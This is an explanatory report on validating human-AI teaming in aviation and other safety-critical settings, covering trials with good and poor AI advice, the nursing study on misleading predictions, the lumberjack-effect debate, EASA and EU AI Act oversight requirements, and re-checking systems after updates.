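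A team can also change the criteria after seeing the results. If the limit for noticing the frozen display is 30 seconds and three controllers take 40, the team might decide that the limit should have been 45. To guard against this, the team should give its scenarios, criteria and rules for excluding data to someone outside the project before the first session. In the US, the NRC can review these details in advance, and the FDA encourages manufacturers to submit a draft protocol. After the trial, someone who did not do the original analysis should check it.

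A simulator may also remove the pressure to save time. A controller can reject every doubtful proposal in a trial because no airline complains about the delay. The NRC lists this lack of conflict between productivity and safety as a possible limitation. The team can reduce the problem by giving participants realistic traffic targets, and should report how far the conditions still differed from normal work.

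### Evaluating new kinds of teaming in aviation

These procedures work best when assessors already know what a competent operator should do. New aircraft may divide the work differently, for example by having one person supervise several aircraft. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues write in a 2025 NASA paper, *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, that the industry has no well-established, agreed guide to validating the assumptions about people in aircraft safety assessments. After the 737 MAX accidents, aviation authorities asked two standards committees to address such assumptions, and a subcommittee has begun drafting reports.

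Neogi and colleagues argue that many assumptions about new kinds of teaming will need fresh evidence, including evidence from simulations with pilots. A safety assessment should rely on a pilot to handle a fault only if the pilot has enough time, enough awareness of the situation and the necessary skill. A trial can test all three by introducing a fault without warning and recording when the pilot notices it, understands it and acts.

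They also want researchers to study how people succeed, and cite a review of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55% of the incidents, and in more than 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. A trial that only counts departures from procedure would miss this skill, so trials should include at least one fault without a procedure and record how the operators handle it.

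Computer simulation can help a team choose scenarios before recruiting participants. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University modelled a day of drone deliveries in which five vehicles made 60 flights and one vehicle had a degraded battery. No monitoring method they tried detected the problem perfectly. Accuracy depended on who had the relevant information and when they checked it, and a heavy workload could delay a check until it was too late. Because the agents were simulated, the results can suggest when monitoring is likely to fail but not how often real operators would fail.

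Another team, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extended STPA to look for unsafe combinations of actions by people and machines. Analysts using the extended method look for gaps and overlaps in authority, and for problems when authority passes from one person or machine to another. These problems would also make good trial scenarios. For example, a controller might hand over her sector just as the adviser changes mode, with each controller assuming that the other has noticed the change.

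*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, offers a more detailed checklist. It contains 165 requirements in eight areas, from design to whether the organisation is ready to use the system. EUROCONTROL applied them to three prototypes:

- a cockpit assistant that helps a single pilot recover after being startled;
- one that helps a crew choose another airport when weather or a closure prevents a landing;
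- an assistant for remote control towers that can take some actions unless the controller vetoes them.

The prototypes are advanced enough for simulations with licensed pilots and controllers. Early results suggest that design teams find the checklist acceptable and can use it at different stages of design, but they do not show that systems designed with it are safer. Pass criteria have to suit the kind of teaming. Startle typically disrupts a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds, so the pilot's assistant has to work for someone who is temporarily impaired. For the tower assistant, the trial should measure whether the controller has time to understand an action and veto it.

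Neogi and colleagues accept that no assessment will find every hazard. They recommend introducing new kinds of teaming in stages, starting with work where the public benefit justifies more risk, such as fighting wildfires or bringing relief after hurricanes. Operators would collect data from the start, to catch problems before they cause accidents. Widespread use can reveal errors that are too rare for a trial to reveal. If 100 controllers each receive 200 proposals a day, an error that happens once in 10,000 proposals will occur about twice a day. The organisation will learn about the error only if someone records and reviews such errors, including those that the controllers correct in time.

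## Testing people with good, mediocre and poor AI advice

A validation trial can count how many bad proposals controllers catch, but the overall score depends on how many bad proposals the trial team includes. If the AI adviser performs well throughout, the trial shows only how controllers work with good advice. Testing the adviser and the controllers separately doesn't solve this problem, because their individual scores are a poor guide to how they will perform together.

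### Why separate scores are a poor guide

Suppose the adviser picks the better of two clearances in 80% of conflicts, and so does a controller working alone. If both are wrong in the same conflicts, they always agree, and together they are right 80% of the time. If they are wrong in different conflicts, they are both right in 60% of conflicts and disagree in the other 40%, where one of them is always right. Their joint score is then 100% if the controller can always tell who is right, 80% if she always follows the adviser, and 60% if she switches to the adviser's choice only when her own was right. The same two individual scores can therefore lead to any joint score from 60% to 100%.

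*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which this happened. People did different tasks on the same interface, with help from an AI that was equally accurate on all of them.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

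People working with the AI did better on the bird task than either did alone. On the review task, people would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

### The Ohio State nursing study

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested how people respond when an AI's predictions range from very good to very bad. Their paper, *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* on 18 June 2025 (Ohio State University, *Data Science Spotlight*, 2025). Their article *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) summarises the results for general readers, and Ohio State University's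 press release *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) adds details of the set-up.

The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, and 12 licensed nurses. Each judged ten historical intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. The screen always showed the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and basic details such as age. The researchers compared four conditions:

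- no help from AI;
- an AI prediction, shown as a percentage and a solid red bar, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care soon;
- AI annotations that marked the data relevant to the patient's condition;
- both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10 (the scale is 1 to 10 in the researchers' own article). They performed well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to those who were not.

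Participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. The press release rounds these figures to a gain of 50% to 60% and a loss of over 100%.

Neither summary defines the percentages, so it is unclear how a loss could exceed 100%. They may refer to the gap between ratings for emergency and non-emergency patients. Suppose participants without AI gave emergency patients an average rating of 7 and other patients a 3, a gap of 4 points. The best predictions would widen the gap to between 6.1 and 6.7 points. The worst would nearly close it or even reverse it, with participants worrying more about the non-emergency patients. This fits Morey and colleagues' remark that participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. If the percentages instead refer to the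 size of the error, misleading predictions roughly doubled it.

Explanations did not protect people from wrong AI advice. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect than the prediction, helping people when the AI was right and harming them when it was wrong. Rayo said that the red bar "swept everything else away". In Bansal's online experiment, advice with explanations also did no better than plain advice.

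The algorithm and the participants had different strengths, so they might have been able to correct each other's mistakes. But the algorithm struggled with some cases that people found easy without AI, and its misleading predictions led people to misjudge those cases too. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. Morey and colleagues do not think that participants were lazy or had knowingly left the decision to the AI.

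The study is strong evidence that a bad prediction can make people misjudge cases they would have judged correctly alone. It is weaker evidence about experienced nurses, because 97% of the participants were students. The analysis took clinical experience into account, but 12 nurses are too few to show how well professionals resist bad advice. The participants also rated concern on a screen, whereas a nurse on a ward can look at the patient or ask a colleague. Although 462 people took part, they all judged the same ten cases, only some of which had misleading predictions.

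### Joint activity testing

The Ohio State group calls its approach joint activity testing, and has developed it since 2020. Applied to a system like the air traffic adviser, it involves six steps:

1. Collect cases from the operators' real work, from routine to very hard, and rate the difficulty of each.
2. Sort the cases by how well the AI handles them, and include several where it does well, several where it struggles and several where it fails.
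3. Have representative users work through the cases without the AI, with it, and with each version of the display under consideration.
4. Score performance on the same scale in every condition.
5. Plot performance against difficulty. Ohio State University calls the result a joint performance graph. It helps assessors find brittleness, which means that performance collapses when the work gets harder.
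6. Report the results for good, mediocre and poor AI performance separately, then decide whether to accept the system, reject it or redesign it.

A team testing the adviser could fill in a table like this one. Each entry would be the percentage of conflicts in which controllers act at least 60 seconds before the aircraft would come too close.

| What the adviser does | Controllers alone | With the proposal | With the proposal and reasons | Worst result in any one conflict |
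|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: proposes a safe, efficient clearance | | | | |
| Mediocre: proposes a clearance that is safe but will need a second one | | | | |
| Poor: proposes something unsafe, or misses the conflict | | | | |

The "controllers alone" column has to come from the same conflicts as the other columns. The adviser may fail mostly in conflicts that are also hard for people, and without that column the team would blame the adviser for errors controllers would have made anyway. For the last row, the team can use errors from the acceptance run, which are more realistic than invented ones.

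Suppose controllers working alone act in time in 95% of conflicts, regardless of whether the adviser's advice would have been good, mediocre or poor. With the adviser, they act in time in 99% of conflicts when its advice is good, 95% when it is mediocre and 60% when it is poor. If 90% of the advice in normal use is good, 8% mediocre and 2% poor, the overall figure rises from 95% to about 98%. The overall figure does not show that, when the advice is poor, controllers act too late in 40% of conflicts, compared with 5% when they work alone.

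The adviser may still be worth having, because late actions fall overall from 5 in 100 conflicts to about 2. But nearly two-fifths of the remaining late actions occur in the 2% of conflicts with poor advice, so the organisation knows where an improvement would help most.

#### How many people and how many cases

If every controller works through every conflict in the poor row, the standard error of the measured loss is roughly:

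√(C² ÷ c + P² ÷ n + E² ÷ (c × n))

Here c is the number of conflicts and n the number of controllers. C, P and E are standard deviations. C is how much the loss varies between conflicts, P is how much it varies between controllers, and E is the remaining variation in a single judgement. Suppose these are 20, 15 and 40 percentage points. With 100 controllers and 2 conflicts, the standard error is 14.5 points. With 20 controllers and 10 conflicts, it is 7.7 points, although both trials collect 200 judgements.

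Recruiting more people therefore can't make up for using too few cases. This also applies to the nursing study, whose results are probably precise for its ten cases but less certain for misleading predictions in general. Most of the Ohio State group's other projects had only 20 to 30 participants, which can be enough if the cases are varied.

#### Costs and limits

Morey and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slow, expensive and hard to run without expertise. They also warn against simply patching the failures a test reveals, because every test misses some failures and a patch can introduce new ones. They prefer changes that help people recognise and recover from failures. The "planning on level flight" label is one such change because it would also help in situations the trial left out.

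Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing* describes a 2021 conference poster on applying the method in four domains. Morey and colleagues report that each test has revealed significant vulnerabilities. They do not report whether systems that passed later had fewer accidents, and they developed the method, so they have an interest in it. The basic requirement to test people and AI together, at several levels of AI performance, is sound even if a team uses none of the group's graphs.

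### What 106 experiments show on average

Vaccaro and colleagues looked more broadly at how people perform with AI. They screened 5,126 papers and found 74, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. These papers reported 106 experiments and 370 results. Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

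| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
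| The same, for tasks that create text, images or other content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI usually helped people, but the combination did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people alone did better than the AI alone. The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

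In over 95% of the combinations, a person received the AI's output and made the final decision, as with the adviser. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the task to the person and others to the AI in advance. Their average result was positive, at 0.22, but far too uncertain to recommend the approach.

The right comparison depends on whether the organisation could let the adviser act alone. If the law or safety requires a controller to approve every clearance, the comparison is between her performance with the adviser and without it. If the adviser could act alone, the −0.54 is a reason to check whether human approval improves the result. It isn't a reason to remove the controller, because a few errors that would be disastrous without her may barely change an average score.

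The results also varied widely between experiments, and chance explains only about 2% of that variation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* gives one reason to be cautious about applying the average to professional operators. Participants typically had one session, no practice and a median of 30 trials, and they were told the right answers in only 10 of the 74 studies. The average therefore mainly describes beginners who had little chance to learn to tell when the AI was wrong.

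The meta-analysis and the nursing study are compatible. Vaccaro and colleagues averaged over cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, so a gain of 0.64 is possible even if performance fell sharply when the AI was wrong, as it did at Ohio State.

### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

Designers also have to decide how much the adviser should do. It could highlight two converging aircraft and leave the solution to the controller, propose a clearance, or send the clearance to the pilot by itself. Researchers call this the **degree of automation**, which rises as automation takes over more of four stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

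In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. They found that more automation improved performance while the automation worked, but made people perform worse when it broke down and they had to take over. They called this the **lumberjack effect**, because taller trees fall harder. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes the usual explanation, that operators have poorer situation awareness when automation does more of the work.

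Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then measured how well the rankings matched. A value of 1 means performance always improved with more automation, and −1 means it always got worse. The average was 0.51 across 16 experiments for performance in normal operation, and −0.34 across nine experiments for performance after a breakdown. Situation awareness and workload both fell on average as automation increased (−0.29 and −0.24), but the results for both were inconsistent across experiments.

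The trade-off seemed sharpest when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. The figure for performance after a breakdown was −0.90 across that boundary, but judging from the results listed for each experiment, it appears to rest on only two experiments, both with students. If the result holds, it would be an important warning about the adviser, which crosses the boundary whenever it proposes a clearance.

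The method also has weaknesses. The rankings record whether differences were statistically significant, not how large they were. Onnasch and colleagues counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor situation awareness, so the link between poor awareness and poor performance comes partly from how they defined awareness.

### Results from professional operators

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. One of those four used military personnel on a task outside their expertise. Another, by Metzger and Parasuraman, is the closest to the adviser because it tested en-route air traffic controllers. It found that the degree of automation had no effect on performance, workload or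 situation awareness, either in normal operation or after a breakdown.

Their own evidence comes from nuclear control-room simulators. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four older studies, including two experiments from 2002 on computers that help operators carry out written procedures. In the first, at the French company EDF, more automation made normal work more efficient but did not affect how people handled failures. Most of the participants were engineers, who worked alone and did not have to use the computerised procedures. Jamieson and Skraaning's summary table nevertheless lists them as licensed operators.

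The second experiment tested licensed crews at the Halden research centre in Norway with four degrees of procedure automation. Jamieson and Skraaning published it in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Workload and the handling of failures did not change as predicted. But operators reported more difficulty in carrying out procedures as automation increased, which did fit the prediction.

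In another of the four studies, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power and prompted the operators to act when something failed. Experts who examined the records identified 17 moments when operators had probably lost track of what the plant was doing. On closer analysis, the researchers did not find the loss of performance they had expected.

### The replies

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections to the 2019 paper:

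- The computer that supported the operators never failed. A valve in the plant did, and the computer was still there to help.
- The measure of situation awareness asked which readings were important, not what their current values were.
- Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' ratings.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The experiment had no measure of normal performance to compare with performance after a failure.

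Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and still concluded that the evidence does not support applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

The first objection is the most serious, because an experiment on how automation helps crews deal with a stuck valve cannot show how they would manage if the automation itself stopped or gave wrong instructions. Jamieson and Skraaning also appear to classify the same result in two ways. Their 2018 table lists the experiment under normal performance and leaves the failure column empty, but their 2019 paper treats the result as performance after a failure.

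A study also needs enough crews to detect a difference. If eight crews each try two degrees of automation, a simple comparison has less than a one in four chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 34 crews.

It is still unclear whether the lumberjack effect occurs in control rooms. Wickens and colleagues call the question open and accept that their meta-analysis had few professional operators in realistic settings. The effect is reasonably well supported for students who have just learned a laboratory task, but the realistic studies are too few, and too different from the laboratory ones, to confirm or rule it out for professionals.

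### What would settle the question

The two sides have mostly studied different people facing different failures. Students in a laboratory may have nothing to fall back on when the automation stops, whereas a licensed crew has years of training, written procedures and colleagues who may notice what one person misses. The nursing study adds another kind of failure, in which the AI keeps working but gives wrong advice. People usually know to take over when automation stops, but when advice is misleading they first have to realise that it is.

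A decisive experiment would use professional operators in a realistic simulator and make the automation fail, by stopping in some runs and giving wrong output in others. It would compare degrees of automation above and below the point where the system goes from analysing to choosing. The researchers would measure performance in normal operation and after each failure, and test situation awareness by asking operators about current values. They would also decide beforehand how small a difference counts as negligible, and recruit enough crews to rule out anything larger. Otherwise, a result of "no significant difference" would not settle the disagreement.

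The adviser would suit such an experiment because the supplier could make one version that only highlights conflicts, another that proposes clearances, and a third that sends them unless the controller objects. Controllers would work with each version in normal traffic, then deal with a frozen screen in one run and a conflict the adviser missed in another. If those using the third version took longest to recover, the organisation would have evidence of the lumberjack effect from its own staff, and a good reason to leave the choice of clearances to controllers.

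## Getting approval and re-checking after changes

An organisation may still need a regulator's approval to use an AI system after testing it in trials. Rules already in force require cockpit equipment to behave predictably, but most of the specific requirements for AI in air traffic control are still proposals.

| Text | Legal force | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US section 25.1302 | Binding rule for airliner cockpit equipment | In force since 2013 |
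| European CS 25.1302 | Certification standard that the regulator applies to each new design | In use since 2007 |
| Guidance on both | One accepted way to show compliance | In use |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding law | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal for AI in aviation | Comments closed in March 2026 |
| Second aviation proposal | None yet | Planned for 2026 |

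### What the flight-deck rules require

The US government's online edition of its regulations, eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, gives the text of section 25.1302. The applicant must show that qualified pilots, trained on the equipment, can safely perform all the tasks that go with its intended functions. In particular:

- The crew must have the controls and information they need, in a clear form and in time to use them.
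- If safety depends on it, the crew must be able to tell what effect their actions have had.
- Behaviour that matters in operation must be "predictable and unambiguous", and must let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task.
- As far as practicable, the equipment must help the crew manage the errors that people can reasonably be expected to make with it.

The last requirement excludes poor manual flying, recklessness, malice and actions under duress. The European text, in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA's) *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, is nearly identical. The United States adopted its version six years later, partly to remove the difference between the two sets of standards, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew*.

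Neither text sets a numerical threshold for "predictable", such as how often pilots must predict the next action correctly, so the applicant has to agree with the regulator on what evidence is sufficient. FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) gives US applicants guidance on such evidence, and EASA publishes its own. EASA expects more rigorous evidence when a feature is new, complex or closely tied to other systems. It judges novelty by whether the technology works in a new way, needs unusual procedures, changes how the crew interact with the aircraft, or changes their tasks. A cockpit version of the air traffic adviser would probably meet all four criteria.

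The applicant then writes a certification plan that lists the new features, the crew tasks they affect, the requirements that apply and how the applicant will show compliance with each. EASA recommends starting talks with the agency early, because an applicant who waits may pay for a design that the agency won't accept.

The applicant may assume a trained crew, so the system's behaviour has to be predictable only to someone who has taken the course. The course is therefore part of the case for approval, and a comprehension test can show whether the course works. But training does not make every design acceptable. EASA's guidance acknowledges that regulators have accepted features known to cause errors because they expected training or procedures to compensate, and that this was often a mistake.

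The UK Civil Aviation Authority's consultation document *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* proposes a special condition for these systems because the existing specifications for smaller aeroplanes do not cover them adequately.

### EASA's proposal for AI

In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which would create general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The agency sorts AI systems into levels by how much authority they have. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez sets out the sublevels in *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the training publisher Halldale. The last column applies them to the invented adviser.

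| Level | Division of work | What the adviser would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | AI supplies or improves information | Highlight two converging aircraft |
| 1B | AI supports a person's decision | Propose a clearance, as it does now |
| 2A | AI cooperates, taking decisions as a person directs | Send the kinds of clearance she has assigned to it |
| 2B | AI collaborates under supervision | Share out the conflicts with her and resolve some itself |
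| 3A | AI decides and a person can override it | Run the sector unless someone intervenes |
| 3B | AI decides and nobody can override it | Run the sector alone |

The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming", but in most research the term would also cover an adviser at Level 1B.

Under the draft article on human-centred design, as summarised by the drone website 120magl in *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, the system would have to explain its output to its user, support a shared picture of the situation, let people and AI reallocate tasks as conditions change, and help them manage errors. EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September that explanations should suit the safety and operational context, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested asking applicants whether the human role is realistic in both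 normal and abnormal conditions. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, shows over-reliance moving from the agency's ethics objectives to human factors.

An applicant could formally meet the explanation objective by displaying a panel of reasons beside each proposal. The nursing study gives regulators good reason to also ask for a trial in which operators receive good, mediocre and poor advice.

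The adviser might not qualify under the current proposal, which covers only supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The adviser's engineers trained its policy with a reward function, which is reinforcement learning. The proposal also excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to 120magl. The supplier and the regulator would have to decide whether a missed conflict counts as such a failure when a controller still issues every clearance.

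The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects that the framework goes too far. It told Halldale that human operators must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. This is an objection to all of Level 2. EASA in effect replies by limiting the first generation of systems. It would restrict how critical they may be and would not let safety-related systems keep learning in operation.

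*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of 10 September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to the comments it received. EASA had also not yet issued its second proposal, which would apply the general framework to each part of aviation. The adviser's supplier needs to watch for this second proposal because EASA intends to amend the regulations on air traffic services and controllers' licences, among others.

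In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and Level 3. The comment period closed on 12 August. The paper indicates where the rules may go next, but it is not binding.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

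- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice unexpected performance;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the Act's approach is based mainly on earlier guidelines from an EU expert group, which included human agency and oversight as one of seven requirements.

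A stop button and a reject button would cover the last two points, but they only help an operator who recognises bad advice. The first three points concern what people understand, which an assessor can check with prediction tests and planted errors. Article 14 sets no pass mark for either method.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as managing road traffic, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

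Aviation mostly follows another route. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's main aviation law so that new aviation rules on AI safety components must take the high-risk requirements into account. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to that duty. A supplier of aviation AI will therefore probably meet the substance of Article 14 through aviation rules, and the Act's own dates don't determine when that will happen.

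### A more accurate version can lower the joint result

Approval applies to a particular version of a system. Halldale quotes EASA as planning to allow learning only offline, with each new model introduced through a controlled and documented change. That prevents the AI adviser from changing unnoticed during a shift, but a documented change can still make what controllers have learned about it out of date.

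Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). In their experiment, online workers learned when to accept an AI's recommendations. An update that made the AI more accurate could still lower the score of person and AI together, if it introduced errors where people had learned to trust it. The researchers called an update compatible if it avoids such errors, and measured this as follows:

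compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

Suppose the supplier runs three versions of the adviser on the same 1,000 conflicts. The old version is wrong in 100 of them, all of kinds that controllers can recognise. Controllers have learned to check those kinds carefully, and they always correct the error. They accept the adviser's advice on all other conflicts.

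| | Old version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when working alone | 900 | 940 | 920 |
| Still right where the old version was right | – | 860 | 895 |
| Compatibility | – | 95.6% | 99.4% |
| New errors | – | 40 | 5 |
| Right with controllers who keep their old habits | 1,000 | 960 | 995 |

Update A is the most accurate but gives the worst joint result, because its 40 new errors are all in conflicts that controllers no longer check. Real controllers would catch some of these errors and would eventually adapt, but they would be learning from live traffic.

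The compatibility score has two weaknesses in safety-critical work. First, it can look excellent even if an update introduces dozens of dangerous errors. If the old version is right in 99,900 of 100,000 conflicts, any update that makes fewer errors overall will score above 99.9%. The supplier should therefore also report the number of new errors and describe each one. Second, the score doesn't register a switch from one correct proposal to another. A speed reduction in place of a level change may be safe, but it can still surprise a controller who has planned around the level change.

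Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three datasets, on reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk. They proposed penalising new errors during training, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Srivastava and colleagues found in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) that new errors appear even when engineers retrain on unchanged data, because training involves chance. Yan and colleagues showed in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021) that giving extra weight to cases the old model got right reduces new errors in image classification. The two later studies compared models without involving operators, so they support the engineering method but provide little evidence about how quickly professionals adapt.

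### Deciding how much to repeat

The supplier of the adviser could handle each update in five steps:

1. Run the old and new versions on the same recorded conflicts, including all the critical situations in the expectation table.
2. Sort the changed proposals into new errors, corrected errors, and different proposals that are also safe.
3. Show a sample of the changed cases to controllers who know the old version, and ask them to predict the proposal.
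4. Repeat the acceptance run on fresh conflicts.
5. Choose the response from the table below, then introduce the update in one sector first, with the old version ready to restore.

| What the comparison finds | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| Few changes, none in a critical situation, and controllers predict them | A briefing and a note on the display |
| Safe proposals that controllers fail to predict | New teaching demonstrations and a prediction test |
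| New errors in situations where controllers rely on the adviser | Reject the update, or correct it and run a new trial with poor advice |
| A new mode, a changed display or more authority | A new validation trial, and a fresh discussion with the regulator |

Operators also need to know when an error has been corrected. A controller who still expects bad proposals for overtaking aircraft will waste time checking good ones. The harm is smaller, so a briefing is often enough.

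### Monitoring assumptions in service

Even a system that hasn't been updated can become unsafe if the conditions around it change. Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025) argue in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* that every safety case rests on assumptions about how people and the system will interact, and that some of these will prove wrong in operation. They want the organisation to record each assumption with the evidence for it and the context in which it holds.

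Their process uses two tools, the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram. Assessors use them to examine how design features help people anticipate and control the system in a range of scenarios. This makes explicit the claims that the safety case makes about the system's operators. The team repeats the assessment on a schedule and whenever a signal from operations suggests that an assumption may no longer be true.

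A list for the adviser might begin like this, with invented limits:

| Assumption | What to monitor | Signal for an early re-check |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers enter clearances promptly | Time from radio call to entry | More than 2% take over a minute |
| Weight estimates are accurate enough | Predicted and actual climb rates | Errors grow for any aircraft type |
| Controllers still judge each proposal | Share rejected, and a reviewed sample of those accepted | Weekly share leaves the range of 5–7% |
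| Traffic resembles the traffic in the trials | Routes, aircraft types and storm days | A new route structure or aircraft type |
| Controllers know what the adviser leaves out | A short prediction test every six months | More than one in ten miss a critical item |

The limits should allow for chance. If controllers normally reject 6% of 3,000 proposals a week, random variation will usually keep the weekly figure between about 5% and 7%. A rise to 8% or a fall to 3% is therefore worth investigating. The fall is harder to interpret, because either the adviser has improved or controllers have stopped checking, so someone also has to review accepted proposals for ones the controller should have rejected.

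The first signal in the table would call for a better entry method or the "planning on level flight" label before any retraining, because controllers who enter clearances late are probably busy and retraining won't give them more time.

### Reporting surprises

Operators will not report most surprises unless reporting is easy. For example, the crews who recovered from the false landing mode on flights shortly before the Turkish Airlines accident wrote nothing in the log.

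The adviser could have a button that the controller presses when it surprises her, which saves the traffic, the display, the hidden inputs and the version number. After the shift, she would add what she expected and when she noticed the difference. The report should not count against her, or she will stop pressing the button. An analyst would then check whether the surprise is already in the expectation table, replay it with other controllers, and tell her what the adviser was doing, which gives her some of the feedback that controllers rarely get in ordinary work.

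Reports will miss surprises that nobody notices. The analyst can find these by searching the recordings for proposals that a controller accepted and then had to correct, and for conflicts that the adviser missed and a controller resolved. Halldale quotes EASA as expecting organisations to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. Both kinds of evidence would fit that requirement.

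### Training pilots for surprise

No search or trial finds every surprise, so operators also need practice recovering from ones they have never seen. EU rules already require airline training to cover startle and surprise. The Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and the airline KLM developed a simple technique for pilots to use after an unexpected event and tested it for EASA in NLR's study *Startle Effect Management*.

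Forty KLM pilots volunteered, including instructors and short- and long-haul pilots with varying levels of experience. They had a classroom session and then coaching in a Boeing 737 or 747 simulator, all within a normal recurrent training slot. Assessors scored their behaviour in test scenarios. Pilots who applied the technique were more effective at some important tasks after a surprise, such as collecting information. Classroom and simulator training together worked better than classroom training alone, though NLR concluded that pilots would need more repetition for the benefit to last.

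The results are promising for airline pilots, but the participants were volunteers from one airline, and the organisations that designed the technique also evaluated it. The pilots gave high ratings to the course and to their own ability to cope, though such ratings are weak evidence.

In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Annemarie Landman and colleagues had two groups of ten pilots practise handling control problems in a simulator. One group knew what to expect, and the other met varied problems in an unpredictable order. When both groups later faced a new problem without warning, the second group handled it better. The sample was small, but the result fits the earlier recommendation by Rankin, Woltjer and Field that pilots practise with ambiguous and conflicting information.

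An instructor could use both methods with the adviser. In one session the screen might freeze, in the next the adviser might miss a conflict, and in a third nothing would go wrong. Controllers would practise checking the aircraft's levels and clearances themselves before asking why the adviser failed. When a conflict is a minute away, even a short recovery routine may take too long, so they should learn to separate the aircraft first.
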